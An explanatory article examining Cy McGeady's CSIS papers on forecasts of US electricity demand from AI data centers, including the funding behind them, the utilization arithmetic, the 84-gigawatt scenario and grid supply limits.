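# Cy McGeady on forecasts of AI data center electricity demand

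## What did McGeady write, and what do electricity demand forecasts measure?

Cy McGeady is an energy policy analyst who wrote about the US electric power sector as a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, D.C. In 2024 and 2025, McGeady published a series of papers on how much electricity the country will need as technology companies build data centers, the large computing sites that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). McGeady had doubts about the individual forecasts but thought that strong growth was almost certain and that the country was more likely to build too little power supply than too much.

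That argument relies on load forecasts, which are projections by utilities or grid operators of how much electricity their customers will use. Power companies have to plan on these forecasts because their equipment takes so long to arrive. McGeady, Majkut and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* that a developer ordering gas turbines that year would probably not have a working plant before 2030.

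McGeady worked on the commercial side of the electricity industry before moving into policy. According to a 2026 speaker biography from CEBA, an association of corporate energy buyers, McGeady has spent more than a decade in electric power, including jobs in project development and in modeling prices and grid congestion. The biography says McGeady is now head of energy policy at Equinix, which the consultancy Wood Mackenzie counts among the world's largest data center companies. CSIS now lists McGeady as a former fellow, but all the papers below identify McGeady as a fellow, so they predate the Equinix job.

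### The papers and who paid for them

Six CSIS publications carry the argument:

- March 28, 2024: *Electric Demand Growth and a New Strategic Lens*, a short newsletter piece, tells a Washington audience that demand is growing again after decades of near-standstill and that the federal government should care.
- Between May and December 2024: *Strategic Perspectives on U.S. Electric Demand Growth* sets out the case that underbuilding is the main risk, and what Congress should do about it.
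- October 2024: *Powering the Commanding Heights*, a longer policy brief, works through the industries behind the growth (chip factories, AI, battery plants) and the wider switch from burning fuel to using electricity.
- March 2025: *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, with Joseph Majkut, Barath Harithas and Karl Smith, asks which power sources can serve data centers soonest and proposes federal policies to speed them up.
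- March 2025: *The AI Power Surge*, by the same four people with Smith as first author, models AI growth to 2030. Its fastest scenario is the origin of a much-repeated figure of 84 gigawatts.
- May 2025: *Great Power Competition*, a commentary by McGeady and Riess, compares how France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Ireland are handling the same surge.

*Strategic Perspectives* is undated, but McGeady describes a federal transmission rule of May 2024 as recent and a December forecast as still to come, so he wrote it between May and December 2024. The March 2024 piece followed a CSIS discussion with Rob Gramlich, president of the consultancy Grid Strategies, and Brian Janous, a former Microsoft energy executive. That discussion was probably the February 28 webinar that Weeks (2024) reported on for S&P Global.

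McGeady wrote other pieces for the same newsletter, CSIS's *The Power Line*, on subjects such as nuclear power and the price of reliability. *Challenges and Opportunities at the Intersection of AI and Energy*, an undated paper McGeady wrote with Majkut and Avrey Callis for the Hitachi Research Institute, repeats the 84-gigawatt figure.

CSIS paid for the newsletter out of general funds. The October 2024 brief lists both general CSIS funds and the Clean Grid Initiative as sources of funding. The initiative also published Wilson, Zimmerman and Gramlich's *Strategic Industries Surging* (2024), a Grid Strategies report on rising load forecasts, so the brief shares a backer with one of the better-known tallies of demand growth.

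Both March 2025 papers, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* and *The AI Power Surge*, end with the same acknowledgment of funding from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate, a data center venture that anticipates 5-gigawatt sites, according to the *Bottleneck* paper. That paper also recommends that the federal government speed up permits and help fund the grid upgrades that large sites need. OpenAI would gain if the government followed this advice, so readers have reason to check the numbers, though the funding alone is not evidence that anyone distorted them. In 2024, months before either paper came out, McGeady had already called sustained growth nearly certain.

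### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

Forecasters use two kinds of unit, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. Gigawatts (GW) measure the rate at which customers draw power at a given moment. Peak demand, the highest such rate, determines how much generation a grid must have. Terawatt-hours (TWh) measure how much electricity customers use over a period, usually a year.

Take a data center that can draw 1 GW. A year has 8,760 hours, so at full draw all year round the site would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. Real sites draw less than their maximum on average. The share they do draw is their utilization, and the conversion is:

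annual consumption (TWh) = capacity (GW) × 8.76 × utilization

McGeady and Riess assume 70 percent, which gives about 6 TWh.

The national grid's utilization is its average demand as a share of its peak. According to CSIS's *AI Power Surge*, US demand peaked at 745 GW in 2024. Annual consumption of roughly 4,000 TWh works out to an average of about 457 GW, or 61 percent of that peak. Data centers draw power more steadily because their owners try to keep expensive chips busy around the clock, so adding many of them should raise consumption faster than peak demand. US utilities now expect this. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) found forecasts of 5.7 percent annual growth in electricity use over five years, against 3.7 percent for peak demand.

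Assumptions about utilization can change a headline figure by a third, and McGeady's papers do not always use the same one. In the October 2024 CSIS brief, McGeady converted 10.5 GW of expected data center growth in Virginia into nearly 91 TWh a year, which assumes the data centers run at almost full power all year. At 70 percent utilization, the figure would be 64 TWh.

The *Bottleneck* paper contains a larger error of this sort. McGeady and colleagues wrote that "over 80 GW" of new US data centers could consume more than 800 TWh a year by 2030, but 80 GW running at full capacity all year would use only about 700 TWh. The total is right for 92 GW at full capacity, which is the growth shown in the paper's regional table. At 70 percent utilization, 92 GW would use about 564 TWh. That would raise national consumption by a little over 2 percent a year instead of the 3 percent stated in the paper,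 though this would still be a sharp change from the recent past.

The paper's comparison of forecasts has a related problem, because it seems to mix average draw with capacity. It lists an estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, as 20 GW in 2023 rising to between 74 and 132 GW by 2028. The 2023 number looks like average draw, since the laboratory's consumption figure for that year, 176 TWh, works out to an average of 20 GW. The 2028 numbers look like capacity. CSIS's *AI Power Surge*, by the same four authors, puts the laboratory's baseline at roughly 40 GW in 2024. The increase from that baseline is two- to threefold, compared with the four- to sevenfold increase implied by the *Bottleneck* table.

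### Who makes the forecasts

A data center enters the official numbers through its local utility. The developer requests a grid connection, often a very large one. The US Department of Energy counts anything above 20 megawatts (0.02 gigawatts) as a large load. CSIS's *Large Load Reform* describes a surge in requests for such connections, with waits of up to seven years in some regions. The utility studies whether its lines and power supply can serve the site. It must also decide whether the project is certain enough to include in its load forecast.

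Utilities differ widely in how firm a project must be before they include it in a forecast. PPL Electric Utilities in Pennsylvania told Fortune (2025) that the projects in its forecast have contracts, with financial commitments that often reach tens of millions of dollars. Based on those projects, PPL expects data centers to more than triple its peak demand by 2030. The energy consultancy E3 (2025) calls the national picture a patchwork.

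Demand is hard to forecast partly because the old methods no longer work well. Utilities used to project it from economic output and population, which change slowly. E3 explained in *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (2025) that data centers arrive in blocks of several hundred megawatts, and that their developers can delay or withdraw them faster than utilities can adjust their plans.

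Grid operators, which run the power system across many utilities' territories, also make forecasts. The largest is PJM, which covers 13 states in and around the mid-Atlantic; ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid. PJM adds demand from big new customers to its ordinary projection as "large load adjustments." These adjustments are now contentious. In *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, a state consumer advocate, asked PJM's board to step in on behalf of existing customers.

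The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards, combines the regional forecasts into a continental one. Grid Strategies compiles its own total. Its November 2025 report found that utilities expected peak demand to grow by 166 GW in five years, up from 24 GW in the forecasts of three years earlier. Canary Media rightly calls this a tally of utility forecasts, so it is not an independent check on them. If two utilities both include a project that will be built once, the national total counts it twice. Texas now requires developers to disclose whether they have asked for power elsewhere in the state.

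Other forecasters don't rely on the utilities. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, tracks chip production, chip orders and individual building sites. Lawrence Berkeley builds its estimates from the energy use of computing equipment. Banks and consultancies such as Goldman Sachs and McKinsey publish global estimates. Research firms also build scenarios. In Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026), data centers use the equivalent of 10 percent of US power generation in 2030, or 14 percent if their demand grows faster.

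The figures McGeady cited in 2024 and 2025, alone or with co-authors, show how little these numbers have in common.

| Forecaster | What the figure counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion Energy Virginia (utility) | Growth in data center demand in its Virginia territory | 10.5 GW by 2038 |
| PJM (grid operator) | Growth in summer peak demand, all customers | 25 GW by 2034 |
| ERCOT (grid operator) | Growth in peak demand, all customers | 62 GW by 2030 |
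| NERC (reliability body) | Growth in winter peak demand, all customers | 78 GW over ten years |
| Lawrence Berkeley (national laboratory) | Total demand of US data centers | 74 to 132 GW by 2028 |
| SemiAnalysis (chip-industry analysts) | Total US data center capacity, active and planned | 124 GW by 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs (bank) | Annual consumption of data centers worldwide, without cryptocurrency | 1,040 TWh by 2030 |

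Some rows give growth and others give a total. ERCOT's 62 GW includes homes and factories, while SemiAnalysis counts buildings that may never draw their full capacity. Comparing two of these numbers requires converting them first, usually with a guess about utilization.

### Why growth came as a shock

Rapid growth in electricity use was once normal in the United States. According to the March 2024 CSIS newsletter, the country used 300 TWh in 1950 and 1,390 TWh in 1970, which is growth of about 8 percent a year. Utilities planned for that growth to continue and built long high-voltage lines with spare capacity. But consumption only doubled over the next twenty years, reaching 2,830 TWh in 1990, which is growth of about 3.6 percent a year.

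Some planners had expected the old trend to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) describes the Washington Public Power System, which set out to build five nuclear plants for demand that never came after the energy shocks of the mid-1970s. It finished one, and some customers in the Pacific Northwest are still paying for the others.

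After 2000, growth in electricity demand nearly stopped. McGeady's figures for this period vary. The newsletter puts growth at about 1 percent a year since the turn of the century, the later CSIS commentary at 0.5 percent between 2001 and 2024, and the *Bottleneck* paper at close to zero since 2007. The different starting years explain some of the spread, but not the gap between the first two figures. The October 2024 brief instead gives total national consumption, which rose by 97 TWh, from 3,903 TWh in 2014 to 4,000 TWh in 2023. Sixteen 1 GW data centers running at 70 percent utilization would use about that much in a year.

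A generation of utility managers and regulators learned the business while demand was flat. With few new customers, they tried to hold down bills by carrying as little surplus capacity as they safely could, and demand gradually used up the spare capacity left from the postwar building boom. The 5.7 percent annual growth that utilities now forecast would be more than ten times the average rate since 2001. McGeady and colleagues point out that the country has added large amounts of power before, between 1982 and 1991, when annual consumption rose by about 800 TWh and the industry built 43 nuclear reactors.

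## How far does McGeady trust the forecasts?

McGeady trusted the direction of the forecasts more than the numbers in them. In the 2024 CSIS commentary *Strategic Perspectives*, McGeady advised "a degree of skepticism" about utilities' estimates but called sustained growth near-certain. NERC's ten-year forecast of winter peak growth had almost doubled in two years, from roughly 40 GW to 78 GW, and McGeady expected the next forecast to be higher. By March 2025, McGeady and three co-authors were telling policymakers they could be certain that a new era of growth had arrived.

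### Why the numbers are doubtful

Part of the problem is that a company planning one data center may be talking to many utilities at once. The trade publication REGlobal describes developers asking several utilities about rates and incentives before choosing a site. A utility that counts proposals will therefore overestimate what gets built in its territory. Regional or national tracking would expose the duplicates, but no public version exists.

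Utilities can instead discount the requests. Wilson and colleagues list what a forecaster needs to know about each request, including whether the developer will finish the project, how much of the requested power it will draw, and when. Georgia Power's model already allows for customers who pick another utility, abandon the project or use less than they asked for.

The discounts multiply, so modest disagreements about them produce very different forecasts. Suppose a utility has requests for 10 GW. If its planners expect developers to finish half the projects, and each project to draw 70 percent of its request, they should plan for 3.5 GW. If they expect developers to finish 70 percent of the projects, and each to draw 80 percent, they should plan for 5.6 GW. Planners have little experience to guide these estimates. Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, point to the lack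 of historical data on these facilities and how fast the technology is changing.

Forecasters do not even agree on how much electricity data centers use now. In the October 2024 brief, McGeady cited two estimates for 2022: 130 TWh from the consultancy BCG and 200 TWh from the International Energy Agency. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal statistical office for energy, did not collect the figure, which McGeady called "a glaring gap" that would be easy to fix. In June 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still listed gaps in public information among the main sources of uncertainty. The EIA's outlook that autumn counted data centers within the wider commercial sector, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026).

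Efficiency is a harder problem for forecasters than missing data. A data center's electricity use is how much computing it does multiplied by the electricity each unit of computing takes, and both are changing quickly. McGeady wrote that nobody knew how fast efficiency gains would offset demand, or how fast people would adopt AI services. Better equipment had slowed the growth of electricity use for two decades, and technology companies still had a strong financial reason to keep improving the equipment. But savings on cooling and other overhead were getting harder to find.

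The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) identifies the same two unknowns but is more skeptical about the result. It found no rapid growth in national electricity demand in recent years, only regional variation and higher utility forecasts.

### How far apart were the estimates?

The October 2024 brief gives three main figures for how much annual US data center electricity consumption could grow by 2030. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, estimated up to 252 TWh, BCG 260 TWh and Goldman Sachs 650 TWh. McGeady attributed Goldman's figure to the bank's pessimism about efficiency.

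A simpler explanation is that Goldman's figure covers the whole world. In March 2025, McGeady and colleagues cited the same Goldman report for a forecast that global demand would rise from 400 TWh in 2023 to 1,040 TWh in 2030. That is an increase of 640 TWh, so the brief almost certainly put a global number in a list of American ones.

Without it, the high estimates nearly match. The high and low cases differ more. EPRI's range for 2030 runs from 4.6 to 9.1 percent of US electricity consumption, a gap that WRI, an environmental research institute, puts at around 200 TWh. EPRI's lowest case therefore adds only about 50 TWh. In *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That’s a big problem*, Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, told St. John that there is a lot of uncertainty and a lot of hype.

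### The "baseline of certainty"

McGeady avoided relying on any one forecast. The October 2024 brief covers five sources of new demand, all uncertain. McGeady argued that strong growth in one could easily offset weak growth in another, and that even the low cases would add up to "a robust demand growth story." In McGeady's view, policymakers could treat that total as a "baseline of certainty" and leave the details to utilities and states.

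The brief illustrates this with a chart of possible growth by 2034, which McGeady labeled a survey, not a forecast. The chart omits the low cases, so the table below compares its figures with low ones, taken mostly from the brief's own text.

| Source of growth | Chart, by 2034 (TWh a year) | Low figure (TWh a year) | Basis of the low figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 300 | 50 | EPRI's lowest case for 2030 |
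| Electric vehicles | 300 | 52 | Very slow adoption to 2030, less use in 2023 |
| Buildings and other industry | 50 | 46 | 30 for buildings and 16 for industry by 2034 |
| Chip factories | 50 | 10 | One site in Arizona at full size |
| Battery factories | 45 | 22 | Half the chart's figure |
| Total | 745 | 180 | |

The chart's 745 TWh would raise national consumption from 4,000 to 4,745 TWh, or about 1.6 percent growth a year. The low figures give 0.4 percent a year, compared with about 0.3 percent over the past decade. McGeady was right that even the low cases exceed recent growth, but the difference is small, and 0.4 percent a year is hardly "robust." The true minimum for 2034 is probably higher, because several of the low cases stop at 2030 and the brief leaves out population growth and hydrogen production.

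Removing items from the chart is a gentler test:

- Without electric vehicles and batteries, 400 TWh remains, or 0.9 percent a year.
- Halving data centers as well leaves 250 TWh, or 0.6 percent.
- With data centers, vehicles and batteries all gone, only 100 TWh is left, about what the country added in the past decade.

The argument can survive losing either of its two big items, but not both.

The five sources may also rise and fall together. Battery factories depend on electric vehicle sales, as McGeady acknowledged. Chip factories, battery factories and electric vehicles all benefited from federal subsidies, so a single policy change could weaken all three. A shortage of generation would hold back all five.

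Congress ended the federal tax credits for electric vehicle buyers in 2025. McGeady's co-author Majkut wrote in *An Energy Strategy for National Renewal* (2025) that announced investments in vehicle and chip factories were now in question.

New England's grid operator has lowered its forecast twice. In 2024 it expected annual electricity use to rise 17 percent over its forecast period, and in 2025 it expected 11 percent. Developments Today's *New England still expects growth, just less of it* gives newer figures that work out to about 9 percent by 2035, and reports that the operator now assumes slower adoption of electric vehicles and heat pumps because government policy has changed.

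If vehicles and batteries reach only the low figures in the table and everything else grows as charted, demand rises by about 475 TWh, or 1 percent a year. That is still well above the past decade's growth, but data centers account for nearly two-thirds of it. McGeady designed the argument not to depend on any one industry, but without federal support for electric vehicles, it comes close to depending on data centers.

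The utilities' forecasts have likewise shifted toward data centers. According to Wilson and colleagues, manufacturing and electrification were leading sources of growth alongside data centers in 2022 and 2023, but data centers made up about 55 percent of forecast peak growth by 2025. Factories, oil and gas, mining and general growth still account for some 70 GW over five years, more than the 64 GW that utilities forecast for all customers a year earlier. This is good evidence for McGeady's baseline, though 8 GW of the 70 GW is for hydrogen projects in Texas whose prospects are unclear after changes in federal policy.

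Other analysts have made a similar case. The American Clean Power Association's *US National Power Demand Study* (2025), which S&P Global prepared for the clean energy trade group, describes the variety of demand sources as reassuring. It also warns that the power industry has forecast too much demand for long periods in the past.

Majkut cites "McGeady 2024" for a wider range of forecasts, from 16 to 105 percent growth in demand by 2040. Over sixteen years, that is 0.9 to 4.6 percent a year. Majkut lists the source as *Strategic Perspectives*, dated May 20, 2024. The range does not appear in the commentary's prose, so it probably comes from one of its charts. McGeady collected these forecasts from other people, so it would be wrong to quote them as McGeady's own prediction.

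### A firmer tone in 2025

In October 2024 McGeady treated efficiency as an open question, but the *Bottleneck* paper, which McGeady wrote with colleagues five months later, treated it as settled. They were writing soon after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had startled investors with a capable model that was unusually cheap to train. They wrote that such sudden efficiency gains were to be expected and indicated continued growth in the sector rather than a coming crash.

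Data centers will use more electricity only if demand for computing grows faster than efficiency improves. If new chips do the same work with half the electricity, customers must buy more than twice as much computing before electricity use goes up. The long record supports a forecast of growth. Estimates cited in the October 2024 brief put US data center consumption at 30 TWh in 2000 and 200 TWh in 2022, an increase of about 9 percent a year even as equipment became more efficient.

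But the DeepSeek passage includes no estimate of how strongly demand responds to cheaper computing. And if efficiency gains are a sign of growth, while a lack of gains means each unit of computing takes more power, no news about efficiency can count against the forecast.

The same paper gives a figure of over 800 TWh a year by 2030. That matches the 92 GW of growth in its SemiAnalysis data if all of that capacity runs at full power all year, but it doesn't match the "over 80 GW" in the paper's text. At 70 percent utilization, 80 GW would use about 490 TWh a year.

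Cooling and other overhead could explain the difference only if the 80 GW covered just the computing equipment and every machine ran at full power all year. In that case, overhead of 14 percent would bring the total to 800 TWh. At 80 percent utilization the overhead would have to be 43 percent, and at 70 percent it would have to be 63 percent, which is far too much for a large modern site.

Wilson and colleagues call 100 percent utilization "unrealistic" and report that large data centers in Dominion's Virginia territory averaged 82 percent of their peak draw in 2024. At that rate, 92 GW would use about 660 TWh a year.

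The Lawrence Berkeley forecast implies a lower utilization rate. Majkut reports that its 74 to 132 GW of data centers would use 6.7 to 12 percent of the nation's power in 2028. If the country consumed 4,800 TWh that year, utilization would be about 50 percent, and at that rate 92 GW would use only about 400 TWh. Both rates can be right, because Dominion's compares a site's average draw with its own peak, and many sites probably never reach the capacity they were built for. A fair estimate is therefore 400 to 660 TWh, rather than the paper's 800 TWh, assuming that developers build everything on the list.

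McGeady's last known paper on the subject is more cautious about speed. It appeared in *Energy Transition in New Dynamics of Geopolitics and AI Evolution*, a July 2025 journal issue from the Hitachi Research Institute. McGeady, Majkut and Callis wrote that estimates varied because AI was changing quickly, its commercial value was uncertain and technology companies might not keep spending at the same rate. They put the lowest plausible figure at roughly 50 GW by 2030 and expected the expansion to be "slower for longer" because politics and the difficulty of building power infrastructure would hold it back.

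### What later forecasts show

In November 2025, Wilson and colleagues compared the utilities' forecasts with estimates from other sources. Utilities expected data centers to add about 90 GW of demand by 2030. The investment bank TD Cowen had projected 65 GW, based on expected chip shipments, and the tracking firm Cleanview had counted about 60 GW of projects due to open before 2029. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the utilities' forecasts were probably about 25 GW too high. Correcting for that would lower the forecast for total peak demand growth from 166 GW to 141 GW.

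Neither benchmark is ideal, because TD Cowen's projection dates from mid-2024 and Cleanview may miss some projects. The SemiAnalysis figure that McGeady and colleagues used, 92 GW, is close to the utilities' total, but it measures the sites' capacity, not the power they will draw. If sites peaked at 70 percent of capacity, they would draw about 64 GW, in line with the lower estimates.

Utilities have also underestimated growth. In 2022 they expected peak demand to grow by 18 GW over three years, and by 2025 they had raised that to 25 GW. In their November 2025 report, Wilson and colleagues call the 25 GW figure "actual," though it also comes from a forecast. That report was still the latest edition on Grid Strategies' *Load Growth Forecast Reports* page in August 2026.

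PJM, the largest grid operator, has since become more cautious. In late 2025 it was considering adjustments that could have added up to 27 GW to its forecast for 2030, but its *Load Forecast Report* (2026), published in January, lowered the outlook. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Planning the Grid in an Age of Uncertain Demand Growth* notes that this came weeks after expectations of booming demand had pushed prices in PJM's capacity auction to a record. NERC has warned that delays in connecting data centers make demand harder to forecast, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

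Demand in Texas is rising but remains far below the forecast McGeady cited in 2024, which had peak demand growing by 62 GW by 2030. Using EIA data, DiGangi (2026) reports in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* that the state's weekly average peaks passed a 2023 record in the summer of 2026 and stayed above it for six weeks. The article also gives the consultancy Ascend Analytics' own forecast of a 120 GW peak in 2030. That is about 34 GW above the 2025 level, a little over half the growth in the forecast McGeady cited.

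Ascend's reason is a shortage of supply. Wilden (2026) reported in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* that Ascend expects more than 80 percent of the large customers now seeking connections in Texas to lack matching generation by 2030. Martucci (2026) reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that labor and equipment shortages and local opposition now threaten even projects backed by big technology companies.

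National forecasts still show electricity use rising. Howland (2026) reports in *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* that the consultancy ICF expects US electricity use to rise 39 percent by 2035. That is a little over 3 percent a year, counting from 2025.

Enerdata reports that the EIA expects national electricity consumption to grow 2.2 percent in 2026 and 1.6 percent in 2027, with the commercial sector growing 3.7 and 2.8 percent. The 2026 growth is roughly 90 TWh, almost as much as the country added between 2014 and 2023, and is enough to keep pace with McGeady's 2034 chart. But it is less than half the 5.7 percent a year that utilities forecast through 2030, so their forecasts can come true only if growth speeds up sharply after 2027.

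## How was the figure of 84 gigawatts by 2030 reached, and what does it imply for AI computing?

CSIS's *AI Power Surge* estimates that generative AI in the United States would need 84 GW of power in 2030, up from 4 GW in 2024, if investment kept growing at the pace set after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Generative AI means systems, such as ChatGPT, that produce text, images or computer code. The estimate excludes cryptocurrency mining and ordinary cloud and corporate computing.

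It is also the highest of three scenarios, which differ in how long the investment surge lasts:

- Dot-Com Boom: the surge lasts two years and ends in about 2025. McGeady and the other three authors thought this ran against most expert opinion and included it as a check.
- PC Explosion: the surge lasts five years, until 2028. AI overhauls software and media but changes other industries only modestly.
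- Second Industrial Revolution: the surge lasts eight years or more, because AI transforms production as electricity and cheap steel did between 1870 and 1914. This scenario produces the 84 GW.

CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, a commentary by the same team and the head of their department, gives a range of 40 to 90 GW for the three scenarios. The slowest scenario is therefore probably near 40 GW, less than half the widely cited 84 GW. The team's own papers helped turn the top of the range into a forecast. The conclusion of *AI Power Surge* gives 84 GW as the model's projection without naming the scenario, and the *Bottleneck* paper lists it as CSIS's forecast beside those of other groups.

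### From dollars to gigawatts

The model starts with money and works toward electricity:

1. The team extended recent investment trends to 2030, using US census data from 2014 to 2024.
2. They divided each year's spending by the price of computing to find how many chips the money would buy. Their unit is the H100 equivalent, a chip with the computing power of Nvidia's H100, and its price falls 48 percent a year.
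3. They multiplied the number of chips by the power each one needs, which falls from 1,400 watts in 2024 to 249 watts in 2030. The chips added in 2024 need 3 GW, and those added in 2030 need 39 GW.
4. They retired chips over five years.
5. They added up the power needed by the chips still running.

No step limits the result to what the grid could deliver.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. At 1,400 watts each, 3 GW would run 2.1 million H100 equivalents, but the paper gives 2.9 million for 2024, which matches the 4 GW needed by all the chips running that year. The paper's 159 million for 2030, however, is close to what the 39 GW added that year would run. The team seems to have compared the total for 2024 with only the additions for 2030. If additions grew steadily, the total running in 2030 would be around 250 million.

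These slips don't undermine the 84 GW figure, which falls between the totals produced by two assumptions about chip retirement. With annual additions growing steadily from 3 to 39 GW, the 2030 total is about 75 GW if a fifth of each year's chips retire annually, and 99 GW if every chip runs for five full years.

The 48 percent fall in price is a bigger problem. The team based it on an estimate that computing per dollar triples every two years, which works out to a fall of only 42 percent a year. That estimate includes gains from both better algorithms and better chips, but the team's figure for power per chip includes only gains from better chips. An algorithm that does the same work on half the chips also uses half the electricity, so leaving algorithms out of the power figure overstates how much power demand each dollar of investment adds.

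Under the model's assumptions, the cost of the chips that fill one megawatt falls 31 percent a year, to about a ninth of its 2024 level by 2030. The paper also cites a hardware-only estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, in which the cost of computing halves every two and a half years. With that estimate, the cost of filling a megawatt barely changes.

Real projects look more like the second case. The *Full Stack* commentary forecasts spending of over $500 billion a year by the end of the decade, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt with 39 GW of additions. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes OpenAI's Stargate venture as a $500 billion project that should exceed 9 GW by 2029, or about $55 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the $2.35 trillion of spending by 2030 in CSIS's fastest scenario would buy only about 43 GW.

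But companies have also spent much more than the model assumed. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised their combined capital spending from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, with $600 to $700 billion projected for 2026. Those totals cover everything the four companies build worldwide, but they still suggest that spending is years ahead of CSIS's fastest scenario, and they rule out the Dot-Com scenario's early end to the boom. The model's errors on price and spending have opposite effects on the forecast, so the 84 GW figure could turn out roughly right by luck.

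SemiAnalysis's forecast of 92 GW of growth is weak support for CSIS's 80 GW increase, because the CSIS team calibrated its model with the firm's private data on individual sites. If SemiAnalysis counts too many doubtful projects, both numbers will be too high.

The team also called their result roughly in line with Lawrence Berkeley's forecast, in which demand from all data centers grows by 34 to 92 GW between 2024 and 2028. Most of the apparent agreement comes from comparing different years, because the CSIS figure runs to 2030. If demand in the CSIS scenario grew by the same percentage each year, it would reach only about 30 GW in 2028, an increase of 26 GW from 2024.

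### What a year's delay would cost

In the fastest scenario, AI chips in the United States perform a total of 7 × 10³⁰ calculations by 2030. Training a leading model now takes about 10²⁶ calculations, according to the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The total would be enough for 70,000 such training runs, though much of it would go to answering users' requests.

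Going from 2.9 million to 159 million H100 equivalents in six years means multiplying by about 1.95 every year. If the country fell a year behind, it would have about 82 million in 2030, a loss of nearly half. This assumes that the chips arrive late as well as the power. Total power grows more slowly, by a factor of about 1.66 a year, so if only the power were late and the mix of chips stayed the same, the loss would be about 40 percent.

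Actual growth has been faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100 equivalents sold, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. OpenAI's data center capacity grew about as fast that year, from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW. At that rate, a company that falls a year behind has a third of the computing it planned.

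This is why developers care so much about speed-to-power, the time a site must wait for electricity. McGeady and colleagues wrote that it matters far more than the price of power. They gave the example of the AI company xAI, which rented portable gas generators for its site in Memphis, Tennessee, because a grid connection would have taken too long. The generators cost much more to run than a large power plant.

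### Money and chips

The CSIS team looked at three possible limits on growth and thought that two of them, money and chips, were manageable. In the fastest scenario, interest and depreciation on AI equipment rise from about $30 billion in 2024 to $430 billion in 2030. US businesses already spent $5.2 trillion on interest and depreciation in 2023. On past trends that total would grow by $2.1 trillion anyway, and AI would make the increase about a fifth larger.

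The team then calculated that a 42 percent rise in the productivity of US software engineers would be enough to pay for this, because those engineers' wages should exceed $1 trillion by 2030. They described the rise as getting the same output from 40 percent fewer engineers, but that would take a productivity gain of about 67 percent.

Companies have been able to finance their growth so far, but they are using up their own cash. According to a June 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, five large technology companies were on course to spend more on capital projects than they earned from operations by the third quarter of that year. Further growth at this pace would depend more on lenders and investors.

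The team compared the 159 million H100 equivalents that AI in the United States would need with a projection that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, could produce 300 to 900 million by 2030. The US share would be between 15 and 50 percent. The team excluded the possibility of a war over Taiwan.

The *Full Stack* commentary makes chip supply look tighter. Advanced chip manufacturing would have to grow 72 to 96 percent a year to meet the scenarios, while estimates of possible growth run from 30 to 100 percent. The 100 percent figure assumes no problems at any stage of production. The scenario that produces 84 GW therefore needs chip supply to grow at a rate near the top of the estimated range.

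### Supply as a limit on demand

Utilities connect a new customer only when they can serve it reliably, so electricity demand can grow only as fast as the system that supplies it. McGeady and colleagues called this the biggest risk to their forecast. Demand could fall short of 84 GW even if AI companies wanted that much power, because the power plants and power lines might not be built in time.

This makes the forecast harder to judge afterward. Low consumption in 2030 could mean that companies lost interest or were still waiting for power. Long queues and high prices for fast power would suggest a supply shortage, while empty queues would suggest weak demand.

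In early 2025 there were signs of a power shortage. Data centers in Northern Virginia faced waits of up to seven years to connect to the grid, and gas turbine manufacturers had orders stretching past 2028. Power plants completed in 2023 had also typically waited more than five years to connect.

The team relied mainly on evidence about effective capacity, the part of a plant's rated output that planners count on at peak times. PJM counts 95 percent of rated output for nuclear plants, 84 percent for coal, 78 percent for gas, 34 percent for onshore wind and 13 percent for solar. At those rates, replacing a 1 GW coal plant takes about 6.5 GW of solar.

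The country's rated capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and early 2025, to 1,318 GW. When McGeady and colleagues applied PJM's percentages to the whole country, they found that effective capacity had not grown and might have fallen. They acknowledged that the method is rough because each grid operator uses its own percentages.

By the same percentages, 84 GW would be hard to supply. Developers planned 30 to 70 GW of new gas plants by 2030, depending on the survey, which PJM would count as 23 to 55 GW. Six more years of solar construction at 2024's record pace of 30 GW a year would count as another 23 GW. The total is 47 to 78 GW, compared with the 80 GW that AI would add in the fastest scenario. Batteries would help, but growth in other demand and the retirement of old plants would take some of the new supply. Utilities have to replace a retiring plant before they can serve new customers,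 so McGeady and colleagues expected that delays in closing coal plants would speed up data center connections. They also warned that 70 percent of the coal fleet was at least 40 years old.

They overstated the shortage when they wrote that the country has effectively no spare capacity. S&P Global notes that coal plants and efficient gas plants ran at only 50 to 55 percent of capacity on average over the past decade, so the grid has plenty of unused generation outside peak hours. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid could serve 76 GW more if data centers cut their annual use by 0.25 percent by partly shutting down at peak times. That equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. Ostrovsky adds that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

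### What happened in 2025 and 2026

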